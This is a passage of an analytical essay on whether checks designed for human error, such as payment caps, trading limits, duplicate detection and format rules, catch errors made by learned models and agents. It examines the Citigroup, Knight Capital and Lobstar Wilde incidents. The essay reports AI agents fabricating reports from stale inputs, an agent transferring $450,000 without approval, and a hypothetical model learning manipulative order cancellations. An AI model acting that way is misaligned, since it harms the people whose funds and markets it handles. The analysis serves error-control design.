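# Do checks designed for human error catch the errors machines make?

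## Human slips, machine errors and what a check measures

An operational check is a rule or procedure that tests an action before or soon after it takes effect, and stops or flags it if it fails. Banks cap the size of a payment, hospital software compares a prescribed dose with a normal range, brokers reject an order that repeats the one before, and accounts departments ask for a second signature. These checks were mostly developed for people, who type an extra zero, press a button twice or forget a step. A growing share of the work is now done by learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by hand. Some learned models are agents, which can act through tools, for example by placing orders or sending payments. How well the older checks work on these models depends on the errors the models make and on what each check measures.

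### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from two psychologists, Donald Norman and James Reason. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. He worked from roughly 1,000 incidents and explained them through schemas, or stored routines for familiar actions. A skilled person sets only the overall goal, and each component routine runs by itself when its conditions arise. In Norman's example, he plans to stop at the fish shop on the drive home from his university. The route to the shop is almost the same as the route home, and the routine for the turn-off is not active enough at the junction, so he arrives home without fish.

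Reason classified errors a little differently, by whether the plan or its execution was at fault. A slip or a lapse is a failure to carry out a sound plan, while a mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, recounts the slip that led to his research. In the early 1970s, he was making tea while a hungry cat howled at him, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *What do family physicians consider an error?* includes Reason's distinction between slips and lapses among its medical definitions. Slips are failures of attention, while lapses are failures of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter on the way to work, and may not be visible to an onlooker. A driver who takes the ring road because she believes it is quicker has made a mistake if it is slower, even if she drives it faultlessly.

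The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that some errors are hard to place in a single category. Norman, for example, counts the missed fish shop as a slip, although it was a failure of memory. His broader definition of a slip, as any error in carrying out a correct intention, is more useful for studying checks. It covers typing an extra zero and submitting a payment twice. The double payment belongs with Norman's repeated steps, which include pouring a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of freshly made tea.

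Mistakes are harder to find than slips, because in a slip what the person did differs from what they meant to do. Reason, quoted by Darby, observed that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may still argue about them after they are discovered.

### Errors that learned models make

Reason and Norman sort human errors by whether they arise in planning, memory or attention. Nobody can yet inspect a model's workings reliably enough to sort its errors that way, so it makes more sense to sort them by how they look from outside and how they recur.

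A plausible error is a wrong output that falls within the range of normal, correct outputs. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 was asked the same question three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It produced the dates "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, but they would pass any check that the date exists.

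A systematic error recurs in the same direction under similar conditions, so repetition does not expose it. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building text-processing software, gives the example of a term missing from a program's dictionary. The program misses the term every time, and one correction fixes every instance. Novel misspellings have no common cause and no single fix. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi showed the same difference between two versions of one language model. They asked both about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease and shuffled the order of the multiple-choice answers. One version changed its answer with the order, while the other repeatedly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish between these two failures.

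Errors are correlated when two or more people, programs or models make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce. There is some evidence that models share more of these errors with each other than with people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, compared with 0.41 between those of people and models.

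Other errors come from lost or outdated information about the current state of things. For example, flight prices may change while an agent is buying the cheapest ticket. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 227 tasks with interruptions of this kind. The best model tested, since superseded, completed about 35% of them, and one of three recurring failures was carrying on with a plan that the change had made obsolete. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) isolated the effect in small models. The models had to track whether files were locked, using a history that sometimes stated a file's status and sometimes said only that it had flipped. Answers were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One model, answering without written reasoning, scored 0.99 when the last stated status was still true. When a flip had made it false, the score fell to 0.28, well below chance,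 because the model's answers followed the outdated text. *STALE* (2026), which examines agents' stored memories, stresses that later evidence often invalidates an earlier statement without contradicting it, as when a change of address makes old delivery instructions invalid without mentioning them.

The fault may lie outside the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documented four incidents in which a live agent system fabricated reports, and traced all four to input from the surrounding software, such as error logs that had ended up in a cache and old alerts left in the chat history. The model turned this material into fluent prose, as it was trained to do.

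People make all four of these kinds of error too. The human list classifies errors by their source and the machine list by their pattern, so one error can be on both. A clerk who has learned the wrong tax rate makes a mistake that is also plausible and systematic. If her colleagues learned the rate from the same faulty manual, their errors correlate with hers. Reason (2000) noted in *Human error* that accidents tend to fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. People also act on stale information, as in Norman's mode errors. His worst case is a text editor that accepted commands in one mode and text in another. Someone who typed the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage.

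### A check as a measurement

Norman argued that people catch their own slips when a monitoring process compares what they intended with what they did and finds a discrepancy. An external check cannot make that comparison because it has no access to the intention. As a substitute, it measures something about the action, such as the amount of a payment or the number of seconds since an identical order, and stops the action if the value falls outside an accepted range.

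A check's catch rate for a given kind of error is the share of those errors whose measured value falls outside the check's accepted range. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct actions whose measured value falls outside that range. A check therefore has a separate catch rate for each kind of error, which depends on how those errors change the measured value. An error that doesn't change the value will pass the check, however much harm it causes.

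Software that looks for false statements in a model's output is a check in this sense. It is meant to show whether the model's answers are correct, but Ganesh and colleagues found that existing detectors mostly measure whether the answers are consistent. Such a detector would probably flag the version that gave different answers about the Lyme patient, but would pass the version that answered tetracycline every time.

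Catching an error is also different from containing it. Reason divided error management into reducing the number of dangerous errors and, because that never wholly succeeds, building systems that tolerate errors and limit the damage. The second part, containment, does not require anyone to recognise the error. For example, a daily cap on an agent's total payments limits the loss from a bad payment that looks normal, although the payment still goes through.

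### Ten invoices

For example, a firm might have ten invoices to pay, each to a different payee, for £300, £450, £600, £800, £900, £1,200, £1,500, £2,400, £3,600 and £4,800. In one scenario, a clerk adds a zero to the end of every amount. In the other, a model pays the right amounts to the wrong payees, swapping the payees of the largest and smallest invoices, then those of the next largest and next smallest, and so on.

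| Correct amount (£) | With an extra zero (£) | After the swap (£) | Swapped amount as a multiple of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,000 | 4,800 | 16 |
| 450 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 8 |
| 600 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 4 |
| 800 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 1.9 |
| 900 | 9,000 | 1,200 | 1.3 |
| 1,200 | 12,000 | 900 | 0.75 |
| 1,500 | 15,000 | 800 | 0.53 |
| 2,400 | 24,000 | 600 | 0.25 |
| 3,600 | 36,000 | 450 | 0.13 |
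| 4,800 | 48,000 | 300 | 0.06 |

A £10,000 limit on any single payment, a simpler form of the order limits that trading firms use, catches five of the ten extra-zero slips. The other five started from invoices under £1,000, so they stay below the limit even with the extra zero. A limit of five times each payee's correct amount catches all ten, because an extra zero multiplies the amount by ten. A real system would not have the correct amount and would use something like the payee's usual bill instead. Neither limit stops any of the ten correct payments.

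The £10,000 limit catches none of the errors from the swap. The payee limit catches two, the payments of 16 and 8 times the correct amount. Using both limits catches the same two.

Lowering the fixed limit does not help much. A limit just under £3,000 would catch every extra-zero slip, but it would also stop two correct payments, those for £3,600 and £4,800. It would stop two of the swapped payments as well, because the swapped batch contains the same ten amounts as the correct batch. Whatever the limit, a check that measures only the amount will stop as many payments in one batch as in the other, so its catch rate for swaps always equals its false alarm rate. The payee limit does better because it measures the amount in relation to the payee, and a swap changes that relation. With an added lower bound of one fifth of the correct amount, it would catch four swapped payments. The other six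 are between a quarter and four times the correct amount, and only a comparison of payee and amount with the invoice would find them.

A check can stop a larger share of the overpayment than of the errors. Ten extra-zero slips would overpay the firm's suppliers by £148,950. The £10,000 limit stops half of the slips but £121,500 of the overpayment, about 82%, because the slips it misses are the small ones. The limit also provides containment, because no single payment can exceed £10,000, whatever went wrong. On the swap, the payee limit stops two errors in ten but £7,650 of the £10,450 that payees would otherwise receive beyond what the firm owes them.

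A person could make the same swap by sorting a spreadsheet's column of amounts from largest to smallest and forgetting to sort the column of payees with it, which would produce the table above. An extra zero runs into the £10,000 limit whether a model or a clerk added it. A check's catch rate depends on where errors fall on the scale it measures. Who made the errors matters only to the extent that people and models tend to make errors that fall in different places on that scale.

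### The claim that AI mistakes are different

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* that January, that safeguards against human error rely on patterns that the errors of large language models (learned models that produce text) lack. People err at the edges of what they know, and their errors cluster, so one wrong step in calculus usually has others near it. Errors also rise and fall with fatigue and distraction, which is why casinos rotate their dealers, and people who are out of their depth often say "I don't know". Language models' errors, in the essay's account, come at seemingly random times and spread evenly over topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Schneier and Sanders added that a model's wording is just as confident when its answer is absurd.

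These regularities help reviewers decide where to look. If errors cluster, an auditor who finds one wrong invoice can check the neighbouring ones and expect to find more. If people admit ignorance, a supervisor can spend her time on the cases they hand over. Without either regularity, a reviewer has little basis for choosing what to check.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders accept that all existing safeguards apply to the human-like mistakes models make, and that some of the systems people use against their own errors will also help with models. Making a model double-check its work prevents some errors, although the model may also produce a plausible-sounding but ridiculous defence of what it did. They also list human-like quirks, such as answers that change with the wording of a question, as they do in opinion polls. For mistakes that are not human-like,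 they call for models that err in more human ways and for new safeguards. One such safeguard is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, a repetition that people would not tolerate.

Some of the essay's examples fit its argument poorly. Hospital staff count surgical instruments to make sure none remain in the patient, and bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. Neither practice depends on errors clustering or on people admitting what they do not know, and a £10,000 limit does not either. The argument is strongest against safeguards that direct a reviewer's attention and much weaker against those that measure every action.

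Its factual premises are also open to question. On clustering, *HalluHard* (2026) found the fewest fabrications in Python, a widely used programming language, which hints that models do err more on niche subjects. On ignorance, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on factual questions, repeating each question with different wording and instructions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were confident and stayed wrong in every version. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut that share to 4%. The share of questions that the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty about at least once rose from 2% to 32%.

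So these models can show signs of ignorance if someone asks for them. However, a model that expresses doubt once across many versions of a question is less useful than a clerk who speaks up when it matters. Detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty missed half of the confident errors that remained. But more than 60% of the wrong answers became correct under at least one rewording, which favours the essay's proposal to ask repeatedly.

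Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite view a few months after the essay. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they wrote that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against AI systems' mistakes as against human ones. They were considering only incidents grave enough to do significant damage to humanity, and this judgement was part of their reason for treating mistakes as out of scope. They based it on the record of existing practice with people, which they admit partly reflects their high bar for severe harm. Neither they nor Schneier and Sanders report how often a particular check catches people's errors and models' errors at the same false alarm rate, which is the comparison needed to settle the question for that check.

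## Limits on order size, price and repetition in trading

Trading offers unusually good evidence on how checks perform, because regulators specify which checks a firm must run and publish detailed findings when those checks fail. Most of them are numerical limits, such as on the price of an order or the number of orders in a given period.

### The controls in EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets the EU's detailed rules for algorithmic trading. The rules apply when a program decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Article 15 lists the pre-trade controls, which check an order before it reaches an exchange.

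A price collar blocks an order whose price is outside set bounds. If a share trades at €10, a 5% collar accepts prices from €9.50 to €10.50 and rejects the €100 that a misplaced decimal point would produce. Firms must apply collars both to each order and over a period of time, which matters when a series of orders moves the price a little at a time.

A maximum order value caps the money in one order, and a maximum order volume caps the number of shares or contracts. The two can give very different results, since a million shares might be worth €50,000 or €500 million. A volume limit is cruder, but it keeps working when price data is missing. FIA, a derivatives trade association, notes in its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) that people commonly call size caps "fat-finger" limits, and recommends applying them to changes in existing orders too.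 Otherwise a trader could enter an order for 100 shares, pass the check, and then change it to 100,000.

A message limit caps how many instructions a firm can send to submit, change or cancel orders. An execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

None of these controls will stop a single order for shares in the wrong company if its size and price are normal. The order looks plausible, as did the swapped payments that passed the £10,000 limit.

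### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block is a limit that the person or program submitting an order cannot override, and a soft block is a warning that they can override. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains how it expects firms to use both. The briefing is not binding, but it interprets binding rules. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well.

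It does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can override it, even if the limit stops the order for a while. Traders should also not be able to get round the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. RTS 6 does allow a firm to release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

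Soft blocks measure the same things with lower thresholds, so the trader gets a warning before reaching the hard limit. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Several soft blocks in succession should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

Soft blocks are awkward to use in automated trading. A trader can stop and read a warning, but a program that sends hundreds of orders a second cannot wait for her to review each one. The firm has to decide in advance whether an order that triggers a warning will be held or sent. If it is sent, the soft block only creates a record for someone to read later. If an agent can answer the warning itself, the block relies on the agent's judgement, which may have produced the bad order.

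### The whole order and its slices

Firms rarely send a large order to an exchange in one piece. An algorithm splits the original, or parent, order into many child orders and sends them out over minutes or hours, so that the firm does not move the price against itself. A limit can therefore apply to the parent order, to each child order or to the running total of the child orders, and ESMA expects firms to use all three.

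Suppose a trader wants to sell a million shares in slices of 1,000, and the firm's only limit is 5,000 shares per slice. If she types ten million by mistake, the algorithm sends 10,000 slices instead of 1,000, and every one passes. Only a limit on the parent order would catch the extra zero. If she enters the right total but the algorithm creates a slice of 100,000 shares, the per-slice limit stops it. If the algorithm keeps selling after it has reached a million, both the parent order and the slices look normal, so only a check on the running total would catch the error. ESMA gives loops of this kind as its reason for the cumulative check.

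Under the briefing, firms should also consider the source of their trading signals when they set limits. A signal is an input that prompts a trade, such as a forecast that a share will rise. According to ESMA, some firms now generate signals with neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or generative AI. Conventional trading software then turns the signals into orders, often without human intervention. Firms should consider the full range of signals their systems are designed to act on, and whether the technology behind them is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

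The briefing does not explain how to turn this into a number, which is difficult. Software might, for example, order 100 shares for every point of signal strength. If the signal has never gone above 10 points, a limit of 1,200 shares would block almost no correct orders. After retraining, the model might produce a signal of 40 points, and the software would order 4,000 shares. That order could be a mistake or a good trade of a kind the old model never found. A limit based on past orders would block it either way, while a limit loose enough to allow it would also let through mistaken orders more than three times the old limit. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting their systems after retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

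### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

ESMA's guidance on pre-trade controls came from a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. The crash coincided with an error at Citigroup's London trading business that began with a typical human slip. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructed the error in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the bank's risk. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

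The screen had a field that should have exposed the error by showing the value of the basket. The system calculated this figure by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable and the price defaulted to −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was just the number of units entered with a minus sign. The trader expected to see that number and went on to the next step. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

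A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, counted 65 hard blocks among them in its *Final Notice* (2024). The rest were soft. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its message did not show the total because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A final confirmation box showed what remained of the basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

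| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
| Orders the trading system refused | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped any order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. They stopped 56% of the basket's value but only 17% of its orders, because the average order was worth about $1.3 billion. That was below Citigroup's main value limit, even though the basket was more than 7,600 times too big.

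The trading system refused seven more orders because data was missing or markets were closed. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with trading volume. While it was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders. One of them halted trading in a share if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. This control suspended only eight of the orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more.

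Human monitoring did not help. The team covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. According to the PRA, another team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team first raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the sale ended. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, when a risk screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and lasted until 09:10:30.

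By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended but only 0.3% of the original basket. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the start of the sale. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The selling algorithm, which was meant to get a good price rather than to catch errors, did much to limit the sale by releasing the orders slowly.

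The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order. A hard limit on each order as a percentage of the stock's average daily volume would have done the same. Citigroup applied that limit to orders that took a different route to the market. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added both controls to the London system and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

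The new limits would still miss a more ordinary slip. An extra zero on the trader's $58 million would have made a basket of $580 million, far below the $4 billion limit. The basket covered 349 stocks, so the average order would have been under $2 million. The $100 million soft block would have stopped the error only if the trader had heeded it. As with the ten invoices, a limit relative to the usual size, in this case for each trader or strategy, would catch more of these slips, though it would also stop some unusual but correct trades.

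If a program had made the trader's error, the hard blocks would have worked just as well, but the effect of the soft blocks and the final confirmation would have depended on how the program responded.

### Recognising a repeated action

Article 15 of RTS 6 does not include a separate check for duplicate orders, though its message limits and throttles stop some of them. The corresponding American rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders that "indicate duplicative orders".

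A system can compare the content of an order or payment with earlier ones and flag an exact match. This also flags many correct actions, because a firm may pay the same rent every month or buy 100 shares of the same stock many times a day. Comparing only actions a few seconds apart removes most of these false alarms, but it also misses duplicates that arrive later.

The third method is to give each request a unique identifier. When someone opens a payment form, for example, the software creates a long random number, called an idempotency key, and sends it with every attempt to submit that form. The bank stores the key and carries out only the first request that has it. The bank can then tell two genuine payments of £1,200 from one payment submitted twice, which it cannot do by matching their contents. A program can also safely retry a request after a lost connection.

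These methods work well when a person clicks twice. They work less well when a program is stuck in a loop, and even less well when an agent repeats a request as a new one. For example, an agent might pay an invoice, lose the connection before the confirmation arrives, and find no record of the payment when it resumes 20 minutes later. It might then prepare a second payment with a new identifier and a slightly different description.

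| Method | Double click | Program in a loop | Agent repeating a request as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching content, no time limit | Stops it | Stops identical orders | Misses it if the description differs |
| Matching content within five seconds | Stops it | Stops a fast loop, misses a slow one | Misses it |
| New identifier for each request | Stops it if both clicks send the same one | Stops retries, misses new orders | Misses it |
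| Running total against the invoice or parent order | Stops it | Stops it once the total is reached | Stops it if both payments cite the invoice |

The running total works best because it compares what has been done with what the action was meant to achieve. A second payment of £1,200 against a £1,200 invoice exceeds the amount owed, whatever its wording, timing or identifier. The check also allows payment in instalments, which a ban on paying an invoice twice would block. ESMA's cumulative check on child orders follows the same principle. A running total needs a reliable record of what the firm owes or has ordered. The agent should not keep this record, because an agent that has lost track of a payment would give the check the same faulty information.

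### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest American stockbrokers, got stuck in a loop. The program was conventional software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to particular changes in its code.

Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when a parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest the function. In July 2012, the firm installed new code that reused the setting that had activated the old function. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work.

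When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old function and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake, and lost more than $460 million.

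The average trade was for just under 100 shares, so no sensible limit on order size would have stopped these trades. Knight also had a price control, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price when they arrived. It did not apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened, and it would not have stopped trades within that range anyway. It would have been hard to catch repeats by matching the content of orders, because the router normally sent many small orders in the same stock.

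Comparing the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it would have been useful, and the SEC criticised Knight for not doing so. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information.

Knight also had a limit that could have contained the loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would probably have ended the episode within seconds. Instead, senior staff watched the positions accumulate on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function on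 those as well.

This error differed from a trader's slip in almost every way, because it was systematic, each action looked normal, and it came from a machine fault. But catching it required no new kind of check. The same cumulative limits would also catch a learned model that kept trading after it had filled an order, provided that those limits could halt its trading.

### An agent that lost track of its holdings

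In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave about $450,000 worth of a cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. The incident looked like a typing error. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported one user's suggestion that the agent had misread the token's decimal places. The agent's developer, writing as pashpashpash, gave a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

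The agent had its own social media account and a wallet the developer had funded with $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to someone who had asked for money, and posted a mocking comment.

Then a technical error made the agent's current session impossible to load, and the developer had to start a new one. The agent's saved files survived, but the 52 million tokens had been mentioned only in the lost conversation. The agent could still read logs of its earlier activity, and used them to reconstruct the routine but not the contents of the wallet. When the next request came, it bought about $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterward. It found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them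 all.

By this account, the agent's action followed correctly from a false picture of its holdings. It had lost information about the current state, like the small models that answered from an outdated file status. In Reason's terms, the error was closer to a mistake than to a slip. But the size of the transfer was about as far from normal as if someone had typed an extra zero. A hard limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped it under either this explanation or the decimal one.

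Such a limit would have to be outside the agent. If the agent itself had checked that it never sent more than it had just bought, it would have compared 52 million tokens with 52 million tokens and found no problem. A program with direct access to the transaction record could have detected that the purchase was only a tiny part of the balance. The limit would also need a cap on the daily total, since an agent could otherwise send the same sum in 450 transfers of $1,000, just as a trader can split a blocked order into smaller ones.

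### Small losses that add up

An error can also be too small for any limit on a single order to catch. Suppose a model trades in orders of $50,000 and misprices every one by 0.5%, always to its own disadvantage. Each order loses $250 but passes both a 5% price collar and a $1 million size limit. A cumulative loss limit of $250,000 stops the model after 1,000 orders, when it has traded $50 million.

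The cumulative limit works because the errors all go in the same direction, so the loss grows to $250 × *n* after *n* orders. If another model's errors were larger but random, with each order gaining or losing about 1%, or $500, most of the gains and losses would cancel. As long as those errors were independent, the typical size of their total, measured by its standard deviation, would be only $500 × √*n*.

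| Orders | Loss from the systematic 0.5% error | Typical net gain or loss from random 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $500 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $15,800 |

The random error is more serious on a single order, but after 1,000 orders the systematic error has cost nearly 16 times as much. The random total would not typically reach $250,000 until the model had placed 250,000 orders. A cumulative limit is therefore well suited to catching systematic error, a fault of learned models that single-order limits miss, and random errors alone rarely trigger it.

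The loss limit can fail in several ways. If it resets each morning and the model places 900 orders a day, the firm will lose $225,000 every day without triggering it, or $4.5 million over 20 trading days. Profits can also hide the error. If the trades would have earned $200 each at the right price, the net loss falls to $50 an order and the limit triggers only after 5,000 orders. In the worst case, the firm uses the faulty model to value its own holdings, and its accounts show no loss. The limit therefore needs prices from another source.

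A cumulative limit also has to trigger some action when it is reached. RTS 6 requires every firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can cancel orders from one source without stopping the rest. A person can operate the switch, or a limit can trigger it automatically. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group if they lost too much, but it had no equivalent for the router that failed.

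A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. Stopping Knight's router would have left the firm with the positions it had already built up. At Citigroup, the trader noticed the wrong position more than three minutes before the orders were off the market. An execution throttle or an automatic loss limit avoids that delay, though it may also halt a properly working strategy during an hour of losses.

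### Controls outside the model

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body of banks, investors and other market participants, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that existing controls already deal with most of the risk from AI in trading. It reasons that price collars, size caps and limits tied to profit and loss sit between the model and the market. These controls do not depend on AI, and they cap the exposure a model can create even if nobody can explain its output. FMSB expects attempts to interpret complex models to run into practical limits, so it recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring outputs and keeping these controls independent.

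The Citigroup and Knight cases support the point about where controls are placed. A limit on the whole basket at Citigroup, or an enforced position limit at Knight, would have worked even if nobody understood the cause of the error. The cases also show that a firm can have many controls and still lack the one it needs. FMSB based its observations on discussions with practitioners, who have an interest in the existing framework being found adequate, and its review does not report how many model errors the gates have stopped.

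Some of FMSB's own examples show where these limits are weaker. In one hypothetical case, a learned model that quotes corporate bond prices treats a price movement caused by its own trades as a signal to trade, so it trades faster and pushes the price further. In another, a model discovers that it gets better results by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which can amount to market manipulation. Every order might be within its limits. FMSB accepts that such cases need detective controls, which look for patterns of behaviour across many orders. It also discusses the possibility of several firms' models erring together, which no single firm's limits can detect.

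FMSB says its assessment would change if an AI system traded without any human supervision or intervention, or if AI were used in the control layer itself. It reports that neither happens in wholesale markets today.

The first condition is less clear than it looks. In the same month, ESMA wrote that orders based on AI-generated signals often reach the market without human intervention. FMSB and ESMA may be describing the same systems, since FMSB counts a system as supervised if people monitor it and can step in, while ESMA was referring to whether anyone intervenes before an order goes out. At Citigroup, however, two teams were monitoring in real time and neither told the trader about the error. The hard limits did far more to contain the damage. Supervision of that kind is a weak basis for confidence about AI. Outside wholesale markets, Lobstar Wilde already traded and made transfers without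 anyone's approval, and no independent limit stopped it from emptying its wallet of the token.

The second condition could develop gradually. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the effect of their orders during the day and adjust their pre-trade limits as the market changes. Conventional software can do that with fixed rules. If a firm gave the task to a learned model, the same error about the market could produce a bad order and loosen the limit that should have stopped it.

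## Format rules and reconciliation of accounts

Trading limits check the size or frequency of an action. Invoices, ledgers and patient files mostly go through two other kinds of check. A format rule tests one record by itself, while reconciliation compares two records of the same events, such as a ledger and a bank statement.

### What a format rule tests

Most format rules test one of four things. A type rule requires the right kind of value, so an amount must be a number and cannot contain the letter O. A range rule sets bounds, such as 1 to 12 for a month or a minimum and maximum for a dose. A permitted-values rule accepts only entries from a list, such as the accounts in a firm's ledger. A required-field rule rejects a record if a required field, such as the payee, is blank.

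Format rules catch many typing errors, because a mistyped value is often invalid. There is no 31 February, and no list of accounts includes "Hostign". The rules don't catch plausible errors, such as a clerk's wrong choice from a drop-down menu, because every item on the menu is valid.

Restricting a model's choices can still reduce errors. Digits, an accounting software company, tested how well models assign transactions to accounts. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), blocking any account outside the client's own list reduced wrong assignments. The remaining errors all used accounts on the list, so a format rule could not catch them.

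### Errors in ultrasound records

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, compared human and model errors on the same records. The task was to fill in a 185-field form from free-text ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. The researchers used 49 reports from one Canadian clinic and scored every field against a reference an expert had prepared.

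A clinical research assistant got 98.4% of the fields right, and the best of three small open models, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0%. That is about 3 wrong fields per report for the assistant and 26 for the model. The model's accuracy varied widely by type of field.

| Field type | Fields on the form | Model's accuracy | Implied wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% | 0.05 |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% | 0.4 |
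| Text | 19 | 80.0% | 3.8 |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% | 35.6 |

The last column adds up to about 40 wrong fields per report instead of 26, and the paper does not explain the difference. With either total, the date and number fields account for less than 2% of the model's errors. Those were mostly the errors that rules could detect, such as a measurement with a part missing.

The software already included format rules that checked completeness and data types and converted categories to a standard vocabulary. In the text and category fields, the model often left out a finding or put a term in the wrong category, but the resulting record was still well formed. Even an omission could satisfy a required-field rule, because the form allows a value for anything the report does not mention.

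The assistant rarely misread the clinical content. A common error was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but fail to split them across three fields. One such error could make three fields wrong, which is about the average number of wrong fields per report. A type rule that accepts only a number would catch the error if the assistant had entered "23 x 14 x 9" in one field.

Format rules therefore seem to work much better on this person's errors than on this model's. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one assistant and Li and colleagues don't report human accuracy by field type. Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but nothing in the study suggests that rules would detect the remaining ones more easily.

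### A payment in the wrong account

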